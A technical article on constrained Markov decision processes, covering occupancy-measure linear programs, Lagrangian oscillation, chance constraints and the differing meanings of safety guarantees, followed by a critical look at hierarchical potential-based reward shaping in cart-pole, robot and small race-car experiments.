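# Constrained Markov decision processes and safe model-based reinforcement learning with high-probability guarantees on policy updates

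## Constrained decision problems and what a guarantee can promise

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step to collect reward while keeping one or more expected costs within set limits. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to behave from the results of its own actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a single number. The designers of a self-driving car want it to arrive, avoid collisions and ride smoothly, and combining these goals into one number requires them to decide beforehand how many minutes of journey time a collision is worth. A CMDP instead keeps the harms separate from the reward and sets a limit on each.

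Learning adds a difficulty because the agent usually starts without knowing how its environment responds, and it improves its policy (its rule for choosing actions) through many small updates. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) points out that a slight change in a policy's parameters can have unexpected consequences for its performance. These are a nuisance in a simulator but may be intolerable on a real road, so researchers have designed algorithms that keep the current policy until data show, with a stated probability, that a replacement is safe. Such a guarantee can mean several different things, and distinguishing them requires some definitions.

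### States, policies, costs and budgets

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of a cart. An action is something the agent can do there, such as push left. The transition rule p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that, given s and a, this probability doesn't depend on anything that happened earlier. The agent also receives a reward R at each step. A policy π gives, for every state, a probability for each available action. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode, or trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Many papers discount that sum by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1.

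All this describes an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). The constrained version adds a cost C, a signal that counts harm, and a budget d, the most that the expected cumulative cost may reach. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_C(\pi) \le d,$$

$$V_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad V_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

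When there are several costs, each has its own budget. Papers write the same problem in different ways. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, add up costs over a fixed number of steps H without discounting, while other papers reverse the sign and require a "safety reward" to stay above a minimum.

A policy is feasible if it meets every budget. The definition doesn't ensure that a feasible policy exists, so theorems have to assume one does. Many make the slightly stronger assumption that some policy stays strictly below every budget. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call such a policy a Slater policy and describe the assumption as standard.

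The meaning of a budget depends on what the cost counts. Berducci and Grosu use the simplest cost, which is 1 at the step where the agent violates a safety requirement and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends at the violation. Each episode therefore costs at most 1, and without discounting the expected cost is the probability of failure. Discounting can make the expected cost much lower than that probability. With γ = 0.99, a crash 100 steps into an episode adds only 0.37 to the cost, so a budget of 0.1 would allow crashes in 27% of episodes if they all came that late.

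### A fast action and a slow one

In an invented problem with one decision per episode, a fast action gives reward 10 and has expected cost 0.3, while a slow action gives reward 4 and has expected cost 0.05. The budget is 0.1.

A policy here is a single number x, the probability of playing fast. Its expected reward is 4 + 6x and its expected cost is 0.05 + 0.25x. The cost stays within the budget as long as x is at most 0.2, and reward rises with x, so the best policy plays fast 20% of the time and has an expected reward of 5.2. An agent that could not randomise would always have to play slow, with an expected reward of 4.

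This need for randomness separates CMDPs from ordinary MDPs, which always have an optimal policy that fixes one action per state, as *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) notes. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), gives a two-state example in which the best policy also depends on where episodes start. The agent starts on the left with probability β and on the right otherwise. Moving from left to right earns +1 in reward but −1 on the constrained quantity, whose average must not fall below zero. Starting on the right earns +1 on both. If later steps are fully discounted, the best policy for β above one half stays on the left with probability (2β − 1)/β. This probability is 0.75 if the agent starts on the left 80% of the time, and 0.33 if it starts there 60% of the time. The best policy on the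 left therefore depends on how often the agent starts on the right, even though the agent knows which state it is in. This is because the constraint applies to the average over all episodes, so gains from starting on the right can offset losses from moving there.

The same post notes that engineers may find it hard to justify a product that relies on a randomised policy, since this raises questions of accountability. But ruling out randomness makes the problem computationally hard. The post also proves that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every large problem. The amount of randomness needed is modest, though. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) shows that for some optimal policies, the number of constraints limits the randomisation over any trajectory.

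We can add a comfort requirement to the example. The fast action causes discomfort of 0.6 and the slow one 0.2, so the 20% mixture has an expected discomfort of 0.28. A discomfort budget of 0.3 changes nothing. A budget of 0.24 cuts the fast share to 10% and the reward to 4.6, and it leaves a quarter of the safety budget unused. A budget of 0.15 would leave no feasible policy, although always playing slow would be well within the safety limit. The formulation does not rank the budgets, so exceeding the comfort budget makes a policy just as inadmissible as exceeding the safety budget. Berducci and Grosu rank safety above the target and the target above comfort, and they put budgets only on the safety requirements.

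### The linear program

With one decision, reward and cost are straight-line functions of x. With many states they are not straight-line functions of the policy, because an action taken now changes which states the agent meets later. The standard way round this describes a policy by how often it visits each pair of state and action. This frequency is the occupancy measure:

$$q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

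The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Expected return is now a plain weighted sum, since each pair contributes its reward times its frequency, and the same holds for cost. The CMDP becomes a linear program, a maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints:

$$\max_{q\ge 0}\;\sum_{s,a} q(s,a)R(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)C(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,d,$$

$$\sum_a q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}p(s\mid s',a')\,q(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s.$$

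Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The last line requires the time spent in a state to equal the share of starts there plus the flow arriving from elsewhere. Without this constraint, a solver could assign all the time to the state with the highest reward, even if the agent can't reach it. The solution gives the policy π(a | s) = q(s, a) / Σ q(s, a′), where the sum runs over the actions in s. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) uses this discounted form, and *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) uses the counterpart for fixed-length episodes, with separate frequencies for each time step. In the two-action example, the solution is 0.2 for fast and 0.8 for slow.

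Solvers handle such programs well when the states are few and p is known. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) cites the absence of these two conditions as a main reason CMDPs had not been popular in reinforcement learning. One can estimate p from data and solve the program with the estimate, but HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues warn that the estimated problem may have no feasible policy even when the true one does. This difficulty does not arise without constraints. Their algorithm searches over all transition rules consistent with the data, and these very probably include the true one.

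### Why a fixed penalty does not settle the matter

The other classical route replaces the budget with a price. The Lagrangian of the problem is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(V_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

where the multiplier λ is the amount of reward that one unit of cost cancels. For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary MDP with reward R − λC, and any standard algorithm applies. It is tempting to think that the right λ would solve the constrained problem too.

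In the example, the penalised score of fast is 10 − 0.3λ and that of slow is 4 − 0.05λ. When λ is below 24, fast scores higher, so the agent always chooses it and incurs three times the permitted cost. When λ is above 24, slow scores higher. At exactly 24, fast, slow and every mixture of them score the same.

| Policy | Reward | Safety cost | Discomfort | Reward − 24 × safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
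| Always slow | 4.0 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Fast 10% of the time | 4.6 | 0.075 | 0.24 | 2.8 |
| Fast 20% of the time | 5.2 | 0.100 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| Always fast | 10.0 | 0.300 | 0.60 | 2.8 |

The multiplier 24 gives the correct optimal value, since adding λd = 2.4 back to the maximum penalised reward gives 5.2, the constrained optimum. It is also the rate at which the optimal reward rises as the budget loosens, so a budget of 0.11 would allow 5.44. Theorists call the agreement of the two optimal values strong duality, and it holds for CMDPs in general under the usual assumptions. However, a learner that maximises the penalised reward may still end up at "always fast", because that policy also achieves the maximum.

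*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem also occurs outside artificial cases. In its example, an agent must monitor two regions, spending at least a third of its time in each, and spend as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place between them. Choosing at random between the two moves allowed at each point solves the task. But an agent can't learn the task from any fixed weighting of the three rewards, because if one region has a higher reward, the agent goes there and stays, and if all three places have the same reward, every policy is equally good.

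In practice, primal-dual methods adjust λ as they run, raising it when cost exceeds the budget and lowering it when cost is under budget. Suppose in the example that λ starts just below 24, each adjustment is small and proportional to the gap between cost and budget, and the agent plays the best action for the current λ. It plays fast, exceeds the budget by 0.2, and λ rises above 24. It then plays slow, which is 0.05 under budget, so λ falls a little, and four such rounds return λ to where it started. The agent therefore plays fast in 20% of rounds, as in the optimal mixture. But it never uses that mixture in any single round, and in every fifth round it runs a policy with three times the allowed cost.

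Müller and colleagues call this error cancellation. Most earlier analyses of primal-dual methods add up violations with their signs, so in the example they would record a total violation of 0.2 − 4 × 0.05 = 0. Müller and colleagues count only the overshoots. They add regularising terms to the Lagrangian to damp the oscillation, and prove for problems with finitely many states that the average overshoot per episode shrinks towards zero as learning continues. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the oscillation instead. Their agent carries λ as part of its state and keeps updating it after training, and under their assumptions its long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability one. They acknowledge that one cannot stop the process at some round and use the current policy as the solution.

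### Average cost and rare disasters

An expected cost is an average over episodes, so policies with very different patterns of harm can have the same expected cost. For example, one policy might cause a cost of 0.1 in every episode, while another causes none in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and a cost of 100 in the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of 0.1, so both are feasible under a budget of 0.1, and if the second earns slightly more reward, it is the optimal choice.

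The budget does limit how often disasters happen. If the cost is never negative, the probability that an episode's cost reaches k or more is at most d/k (Markov's inequality). With a budget of 0.1, the probability of a cost of 100 or more is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, which is exactly the rate for the policy with the rare disaster. That rate may not be acceptable, since a fleet that drives 10,000 trips a day would have about ten disasters daily.

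The alternative is to bound the probability of an unsafe episode directly. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study constraints of the form

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\le d\Big)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

in which d is now a ceiling for the single episode and α is the permitted share of episodes above it. With a ceiling of 1 and α = 0.0005, the policy with the rare disaster fails and the one with steady small costs passes. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a close relative: a policy is safe if, with probability at least 1 − α, the agent stays inside a set of safe states for the whole episode. They consider expected cumulative cost generally unsuitable for safety-critical work, because a policy may violate safety in every single episode so long as the total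 amount stays under the threshold.

That objection is strong when the cost measures an amount of harm, but weaker when it counts violations. Suppose C is 1 at each unsafe step. By the union bound, the probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode is at most the sum of the probabilities that each step is unsafe, which equals the expected number of unsafe steps. An undiscounted CMDP with budget α therefore also keeps the probability of any unsafe step at or below α. However, this constraint can be stricter than necessary. If one episode in 1,000 goes wrong and then stays unsafe for 50 steps, the expected count is 0.05, fifty times the probability of a violation, so the CMDP may reject a policy that meets the probability limit. Chen and Paternain propose a family of constraints between the expected-count and probability constraints, which count runs of consecutive safe steps.

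A limit on the probability of exceeding a cost ceiling does not account for the size of the excess, so episodes with costs of 2 and 2,000 count the same if both are over the ceiling. It also makes the problem harder to solve. Lu and Yi note that the constraint depends on the distribution of whole trajectories and that the set of feasible policies is generally no longer convex, so the problem can no longer be solved as a linear program. They recover some structure by tracking how much of the episode's budget remains and letting the policy depend on it, but their main result still assumes a solver for the resulting planning problem.

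### Three promises about safety

Calling an algorithm safe can mean that the final policy meets the budget, that every policy used during training meets it, or that each new policy is at least as safe as the one it replaces. Each of these guarantees normally comes with a failure probability δ, an upper bound on the probability that the guarantee is false.

Theoretical work most often makes a promise about the final policy. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues define this promise as follows: with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy earns within ε of the optimal reward and exceeds no budget by more than ε. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) calls the version that permits a small overrun relaxed feasibility and the version that permits none strict feasibility. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that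 the relaxed version needs on the order of SAH³/ε² samples, for S states, A actions and H steps per episode, which is no more than an unconstrained problem needs. The bound for the strict version is H²/m² times as large, where m is the margin by which the safest policy stays below the budget. With ten steps and a margin of half a unit of cost, the factor is 400.

These formulas describe how the need for data grows, and should be used cautiously as estimates of how many samples a particular problem requires. For ten states, two actions, ten steps, one constraint, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the explicit bound of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues gives about 61 billion simulated transitions. Having ten constraints instead of one raises that number by only 12%, because the number of constraints appears inside a logarithm. The newer relaxed bound has a leading term of two million for the same problem,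 excluding the constants and logarithms that the notation omits.

An algorithm may also return a mixture of policies instead of a single one. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, the output is a mixture of all the policies the algorithm tried. The guarantee holds for the mixture, so an operator who draws one policy and keeps it could draw a bad one. A guarantee on the final policy also does not cover training, and HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues say that violations do occur during training in their setting.

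A guarantee that every policy used in training meets the budget requires V_C(π_k) ≤ d to hold for all rounds k simultaneously. An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot guarantee this, since its first action might be harmful. It needs some prior knowledge, which Chow and colleagues provide through a baseline policy that is available from the start and meets the budget. They contrast their approach with Lagrangian methods, whose policies become safe only in the limit. Müller and colleagues give an intermediate guarantee, under which overshoots become small in most episodes but a large early overshoot remains possible.

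The guarantee on updates requires that V_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ V_C(π_k) with probability at least 1 − δ. Berducci and Grosu similarly treat safety as a property of the algorithm rather than of any one policy. A safe algorithm, in their sense, has only a small probability of returning a policy that performs below a given threshold. Algorithms usually enforce this with a safety test, a statistical check on held-out data that a candidate policy must pass before it replaces the current one.

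Meeting the budget and never getting worse are logically independent, as the two-action example shows. If an algorithm starts from "always fast", at cost 0.3, and guarantees only that no update is worse, it may stay above the budget forever. If it starts from "always slow", at cost 0.05, moving to the optimal 20% mixture doubles the cost to 0.1, which the budget permits but the no-worse rule forbids. An agent following that rule would never collect more than 4. It therefore matters whether a test compares a candidate policy with the budget or with the previous policy, and some algorithms let the user choose the threshold.

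A guarantee for each single update weakens as updates accumulate. If each of 20 updates may fail with probability 0.05, the union bound puts the probability of at least one failure at no more than 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is uninformative. To keep the total at 0.05, each test must use a failure probability of 0.0025, which requires stronger evidence.

### Probability over data and probability over episodes

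A statement such as "with 95% probability, at most 1% of episodes are unsafe" contains two different probabilities. The 95% refers to the data the agent learns from. A different sample would have produced a different policy, and for up to 5% of samples the claim about the learned policy would be false. The 1% refers to future episodes under one fixed policy, where the randomness comes from the environment and the policy itself.

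Lu and Yi's theorem distinguishes the probability that the guarantee holds from the probability of an unsafe episode. With high probability over the sampled transitions, their algorithm returns a policy whose probability of an unsafe episode is within the limit for every constraint. If no candidate passes a slightly tightened test, the algorithm returns "unresolved" instead of a policy.

More data can reduce the 5% or support a tighter claim, but it doesn't change how often a given policy fails. A policy that fails in 1% of episodes will average ten failures per 1,000 episodes, however precisely that rate is measured. The 5% applies to the test as a whole rather than separately to each future episode. If the test wrongly approves a policy because the data were misleading, that policy stays in use until somebody notices. In the worst case it fails in every episode, so someone who knows only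 the guarantee can bound the chance that a given future episode is unsafe by 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%, which is six times the 1% figure alone.

A guarantee on expected cost also has two layers, but the inner one is an average. A δ of 0.001 makes it very likely that the expected cost is within budget, but provides no further assurance about the one episode in 1,000 with a cost of 100.

### Learning with a model and without one

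Algorithms in this field also differ in how they use experience. A model-based learner builds a dynamics model, which predicts the next state (and sometimes reward and cost) from the current state and action. In a small problem, it can do this by counting. If s′ followed in 30 of 100 trials of an action in a given state, the model gives s′ a probability of 0.3. The learner can then plan with the model or train on rollouts, which are sequences of predicted states and actions. A model-free learner adjusts its policy or value estimates directly from experience, without a dynamics model. Using a model can improve data efficiency, meaning that the learner needs fewer interactions with the real environment to reach the same performance. Berducci and Grosu add that a constraint violation on a predicted trajectory does not have the impact of a real one. However, a model does not always reduce the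 data needed. In small unconstrained problems where the learner can query any state at will, both kinds of method come close to the theoretical minimum number of samples, according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022).

Planning with a model also carries a risk, because a policy may stay within its budget in the model but exceed it in reality. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues plan with the most favourable transition rule that the data allow. This makes it very likely that a feasible plan exists, but the real cost may exceed the budget by up to ε. Lu and Yi judge safety by the least favourable rule. With high probability, this pessimistic approach overstates the danger rather than understating it, so it rejects some policies that are in fact safe.

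## Ranking safety, target and comfort: a cart-pole and small race cars

To pose a task as a CMDP, an engineer has to turn plain-language requirements into a reward, costs and budgets. Berducci and Grosu do this for a cart-pole, a standard test problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right along a track with a pole hinged on top. They add a target area and an obstacle hanging above the track. An upright pole would hit the obstacle, so the agent has to let the pole tip, pass underneath and bring it upright again before it falls. The agent therefore can't reach the target without some discomfort and some risk.

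### From requirements to rewards and costs

Berducci and Grosu write each requirement as an operator followed by a condition p on the state:

- *ensure p*: p holds at every step of the episode.
- *achieve p*: p holds at least once.
- *conquer p*: p becomes true at some step and stays true until the end.
- *encourage p*: p should hold as often as possible, but the requirement counts as satisfied even if p never holds.

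Because of the rule for *encourage*, an uncomfortable episode can still be a complete success. The cart-pole has five requirements:

| Requirement | Formal version | Role in the CMDP |
|---|---|---|
| The cart reaches the target in bounded time | conquer: distance to the goal is 0 | Reward |
| The pole never falls | ensure: its angle stays below the falling angle | Cost with its own budget |
| The pole never hits the obstacle | ensure: distance to the obstacle is above 0 | Cost with its own budget |
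| The cart never leaves the track limits | ensure: its position stays within the limits | Cost with its own budget |
| The pole stays balanced as often as possible | encourage: its angle stays within a comfortable limit | Shaping term only |

The costs are the 0-or-1 violation signals described earlier, so the designer only needs a way to detect violations. The reward is 1 for each safe step into a state that meets the target condition, and 0 for every other step. Since a violation ends the episode, the agent can't collect any reward after it.

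This reward is sparse. An agent that starts with random pushes will rarely get past the obstacle, so nearly all its early episodes earn 0 and provide little information about which pushes were useful. Reward shaping addresses this by adding intermediate rewards.

### The hierarchical potential

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, introduced the shaping method that Berducci and Grosu use, known as HPRS. It starts by giving each requirement a score between 0 and 1. If the condition has the form f(s) ≥ 0 and the lowest possible value of f is m, the score is

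$$r(\varphi,s)=1-\frac{\min(0,f(s))}{m}.$$

The score is 1 when the condition holds and falls to 0 at the worst possible violation. For the target, f can be minus the distance to the goal. If the cart is 2 metres from the goal and can be at most 4 metres away, its target score is 0.5. For comfort, f can be the comfortable angle minus the current tilt. If the tilt exceeds the comfortable angle by 4 degrees and can exceed it by at most 20, the comfort score is 0.8.

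The potential combines these scores, and multiplies each one by the scores of all requirements that rank above it:

$$\Psi(s)=\sum_{\varphi}\Big(\prod_{\varphi'\text{ ranked above }\varphi} r(\varphi',s)\Big)\,r(\varphi,s).$$

Berducci and Grosu leave safety out of this sum because the budgets already cover it. With a target score g and one comfort score c, the potential is g + gc. A cart with a target score of 0.5 and a comfort score of 0.8 has a potential of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. At the target, with the same tilt, its potential is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8.

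Comfort matters more near the target because the comfort score is weighted by the target score. If the comfort score drops from 0.8 to 0.2 as the cart passes under the obstacle, the potential falls by 0.3 when the cart is halfway to the target, whereas the same drop at the target would lower it by 0.6. The agent therefore loses relatively little by tilting the pole on the way and has more reason to steady it on arrival.

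The weighting does not enforce a strict ranking. With five comfort requirements, an agent halfway to the target with perfect comfort has a potential of 0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 3, while an agent at the target with no comfort has a potential of 1. This would be a serious flaw if the agent maximised the potential, but HPRS uses only changes in the potential.

### Why shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged

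The shaped reward for a step from s to s′ is

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Psi(s')-\Psi(s).$$

Over an episode with states s₀ to s_T, the potential of each intermediate state appears twice. The agent receives it on arrival and gives it back on the next step, and the discount factors match. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Psi(s_{t+1})-\Psi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Psi(s_T)-\Psi(s_0).$$

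The policy has no influence on the starting state, so Ψ(s₀) shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount. If the final term is zero, shaping changes nothing else, so the order of policies stays the same, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. An agent also can't gain by driving back and forth to collect shaping rewards, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point for loops in general. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the original result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They also showed that, without further assumptions about the problem, no other kind of added transition reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. The argument also holds for a CMDP because shaping doesn't change the costs, so the same policies are feasible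 and their rewards keep the same order.

The final term vanishes in a discounted problem that never ends, because γ^T shrinks to zero. For episodes that end, *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) adds the requirement that every terminal state have zero potential.

Suppose there is no discounting, reaching the target earns 1 and ends the episode, and failed episodes end with a potential of 0. Policy A reaches the target in 90% of episodes, always with a comfort score of 0. Policy B reaches it in 70%, always with a comfort score of 1. Under the original reward, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.7. If the final state keeps its potential, A scores 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 1.8 and B scores 0.7 × (1 + 2) = 2.1, omitting a constant that is the same for both, so the less reliable policy becomes optimal. Setting the final potential to zero restores the original order.

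Berducci and Grosu send every finished episode to an absorbing final state. It would be natural to set the potential to zero there, but they don't state this condition. Some researchers deliberately keep final potentials non-zero, as in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), which relies on the rest of its procedure to recover the optimal policy.

### What comfort can still change

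If shaping preserves the optimal policies, these policies must be the same whether or not the potential includes comfort. Berducci and Grosu do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their result. Comfort can then affect only learning. It may lead the agent to a good policy sooner, and where several policies do equally well on the target, it may influence which one the agent finds. It can't make the agent accept a slightly lower chance of reaching the target for a much smoother ride. It doesn't even break ties in the objective, since policies with equal returns before shaping still have equal returns after it.

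Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, prove the invariance result again and then report that comfort requirements make the learned behaviour more comfortable, without discussing the tension between the two. Their abstract promises an ablation (an experiment that removes parts of a method) by requirement class, but they remove only comfort. They did so in eight simulated tasks. In one, a car has to complete a lap without touching the walls, and the average share of time for which it met each comfort requirement was as follows:

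| Comfort requirement | Trained with comfort | Trained without comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Stay near the centre of the track | 39% | 33% |
| Stay above the minimum speed | 48% | 89% |
| Stay below the maximum speed | 99% | 36% |
| Steer gently | 27% | 8% |
| Change the controls smoothly | 70% | 32% |

A two-legged walking robot kept its body level 80% of the time with comfort requirements and 33% without them. Berducci and colleagues conclude that comfort requirements help in every task, which slightly overstates the results. With these requirements, the car spent much less time above its minimum speed, and in a task where it follows another vehicle, it kept the minimum distance 55% of the time, compared with 85% without them. In the cart-pole, which motivates the ranking, the pole stayed within its comfortable angle 100% of the time in both conditions, so this example provides no evidence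 that comfort requirements improve comfort.

Still, the effects on the car and the walking robot are large for a term that can't change what is optimal. This may be partly because training stops after a fixed number of steps, often before the agent has found an optimum. Ties between policies may also contribute. Without discounting, every policy that is certain to complete the lap has the same return, so a learner can end up with a smooth one or a jerky one.

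A further possibility is that the training broke the conditions of the theorem. The proof in the 2025 paper assumes γ = 1, and its shaping term is Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), with no discount. Yet the paper lists a training discount of 0.99 for four of the tasks, and the 2021 preprint by Berducci and colleagues gives the same value for the two driving tasks. With this mismatch the potentials no longer cancel completely, and the intermediate states leave behind

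$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Psi(s_t).$$

In effect, the agent receives 1% of its current potential at every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes direct rewards, which depend on the level of a score, from potential-based rewards, which depend on its improvement. This 1% is a direct reward, and part of it is for comfort.

Comfort has a big enough effect to matter in the driving task. The 2025 potential also includes a safety factor, which is 1 in safe states and 0 in unsafe ones. A safe car halfway round the track therefore has a potential of 4 if all five comfort scores are 1, and 1.5 if they are all 0. The difference is worth 0.025 per step. If neither amount is discounted, 40 such steps are worth as much as the reward for finishing the lap. In the cart-pole task, where every step at the target earns 1, comfort adds at most 0.01 per step.

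The proof also omits the condition on the final state's potential. So the measured gains in comfort may come partly from the objective rewarding comfort, contrary to the theorem. The ablation can't separate this effect from those of limited training and ties. Berducci and Grosu's 2022 version includes γ in the shaping term, which avoids the discount problem.

### Comparisons with other rewards

Agents trained on different rewards need a common yardstick, because a return of 50 under one reward may be worse than a return of 2 under another. Berducci and Grosu use a policy-assessment metric that plays no part in training. For a single episode it is

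$$F=\sigma_S+\tfrac12\,\sigma_T+\tfrac14\,\sigma_C,$$

where σ_S is 1 if the episode met all safety requirements, σ_T is 1 if it met the target, and σ_C is the average share of time for which the comfort conditions held. An episode is safe exactly when F is at least 1, and accomplishes the task exactly when F is at least 1.5. The maximum is 1.75. No amount of comfort can make up for a missed target, and reaching the target comfortably can't make up for a crash.

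This property holds for single episodes but can fail for averages, which learning curves plot. A policy that always reaches the target safely but never comfortably has an average F of 1.5. A policy that crashes in 10% of episodes and is perfect in the rest averages at least 0.9 × 1.75 = 1.575. The average ranks the policy that crashes higher, so the success rates for each class are worth checking separately.

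Berducci and Grosu compared HPRS with two rewards based on temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always p" or "eventually p". TLTL combines the requirements into a single formula and measures how strongly the whole episode satisfies it. BHNR scores a sliding window of recent states, which gives the agent more frequent feedback. They tested the rewards on the cart-pole and the walking robot, with five training runs per reward, and reported the results as curves of F.

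The 2025 paper repeats the comparison on eight tasks with ten training runs each, and tests every trained policy in 50 episodes. It adds to the comparison the reward that experts designed for each environment, and two weighted sums. One sum gives every requirement a weight of 1, while the other uses 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.25 for comfort. The percentages below are the share of episodes that met both the safety and target requirements.

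| Task | HPRS | Expert reward | Equal weights | Decreasing weights | TLTL | BHNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with obstacle | 87 | 78 | 90 | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Lunar lander with obstacle | 91 | 72 | 91 | 91 | 0 | 49 |
| Two-legged walker | 96 | 99 | 40 | 43 | 45 | 0 |
| Two-legged walker, rough ground | 85 | 29 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Driving a lap | 73 | 74 | 69 | 75 | 32 | 0 |
| Following a vehicle | 99 | 97 | 73 | 81 | 12 | 0 |
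| Four-legged robot | 90 | 96 | 73 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Humanoid robot | 74 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The temporal-logic rewards do badly almost everywhere. TLTL scores a conjunction by its worst-satisfied part, so progress on one requirement does not increase the reward while another is further from satisfaction. Some agents trained with TLTL learned to stay safe but never finish the task. The humanoid was safe in 99% of episodes and reached the target in none, so a safety rate can be misleading without a success rate.

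HPRS is the most consistent method in the table, though several others match or beat it on particular tasks. Berducci and colleagues say it comes within 5% of the best method on every task, which is true when success is multiplied by comfort. On the humanoid task, HPRS scores higher than the expert reward by this measure, 28 to 23, but its plain success rate is 25 points lower. Both humanoids were safe in 99% of episodes, so if the target ranks above comfort, the expert reward did better on this task.

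The 2025 experiments also have no safety budgets. A crash ends the episode, forfeits later reward and immediately lowers the potential, which includes safety in this version, but there is no limit on how often crashes may happen. HPRS policies were unsafe in 8% of cart-pole episodes and 15% of rough-ground episodes. These results support HPRS as a training signal, but they are much weaker evidence about the constrained version, in which budgets limit violations. Berducci and Grosu tested the shaping separately from the update rule that is meant to keep policies safe.

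### Two race cars

Berducci and colleagues also transferred two driving policies from simulation to F1TENTH cars, which are one-tenth the size of a real car. Each car had a laser scanner with a range of 10 metres and a noisy estimate of its own speed. The policy chose a target speed and a steering angle ten times a second. The comfort settings in the 2021 preprint were speeds between 2 and 3.5 metres per second and steering within 10% of its maximum.

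For the lap task, the researchers trained the policy on simulated copies of two tracks, 21.25 and 51.65 metres long, and ran it on the real version of the shorter one, which is narrow and has several tight turns. For the following task, they used one 13.5-metre track for both training and deployment. The simulated leader drove at 1.25 to 1.75 metres per second, and the policy was supposed to stay 1.5 to 2 metres behind it. During training, they also varied the sensor noise, the response of the motor and steering, and the top speed (3.5 to 4 metres per second), so that the policy wouldn't depend on one set of simulator settings.

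In both transfers, the cars did what they were supposed to do on video, including a full lap. But Berducci and colleagues give no success rate or number of attempts for the real cars, so it's hard to know how reliable the policies are on them. In simulation, the lap policies were safe in 97% of episodes and finished the lap safely in 73%. The car-following policies succeeded in 99%.

Including comfort may have helped the policy transfer to the real car. A policy that keeps switching between extreme commands can work in a simulator and fail on a real car whose motors can't respond fast enough. In the ablation, control was smoother with comfort included, but nobody tested a policy trained without comfort on the real track, so its contribution to the transfer remains a plausible guess.

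### Three ways to include comfort

With the fast and slow actions from the previous section, the best policy within the safety budget chooses the fast action 20% of the time and has a reward of 5.2 and a discomfort of 0.28.

A weighted sum subtracts w times the discomfort from the reward. For any w below 15, the best policy is still the 20% mixture, and above 15 it is to always choose slow. At exactly 15, every mixture in between scores the same, so no weight reliably produces a moderate compromise. Problems with more actions can have more intermediate solutions, but the designer still has to find the right weight, which the experiments suggest can be difficult. Moving from equal to decreasing weights cut the four-legged robot's success from 73% to 7%, even though decreasing weights seem to express the priorities better.

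With a separate constraint, like the discomfort budgets in the previous section, the designer can limit discomfort directly and in meaningful units, such as the share of time spent above a comfortable angle. But comfort then becomes as binding as safety. In the obstacle task, a tight limit on tilting could make the target unreachable.

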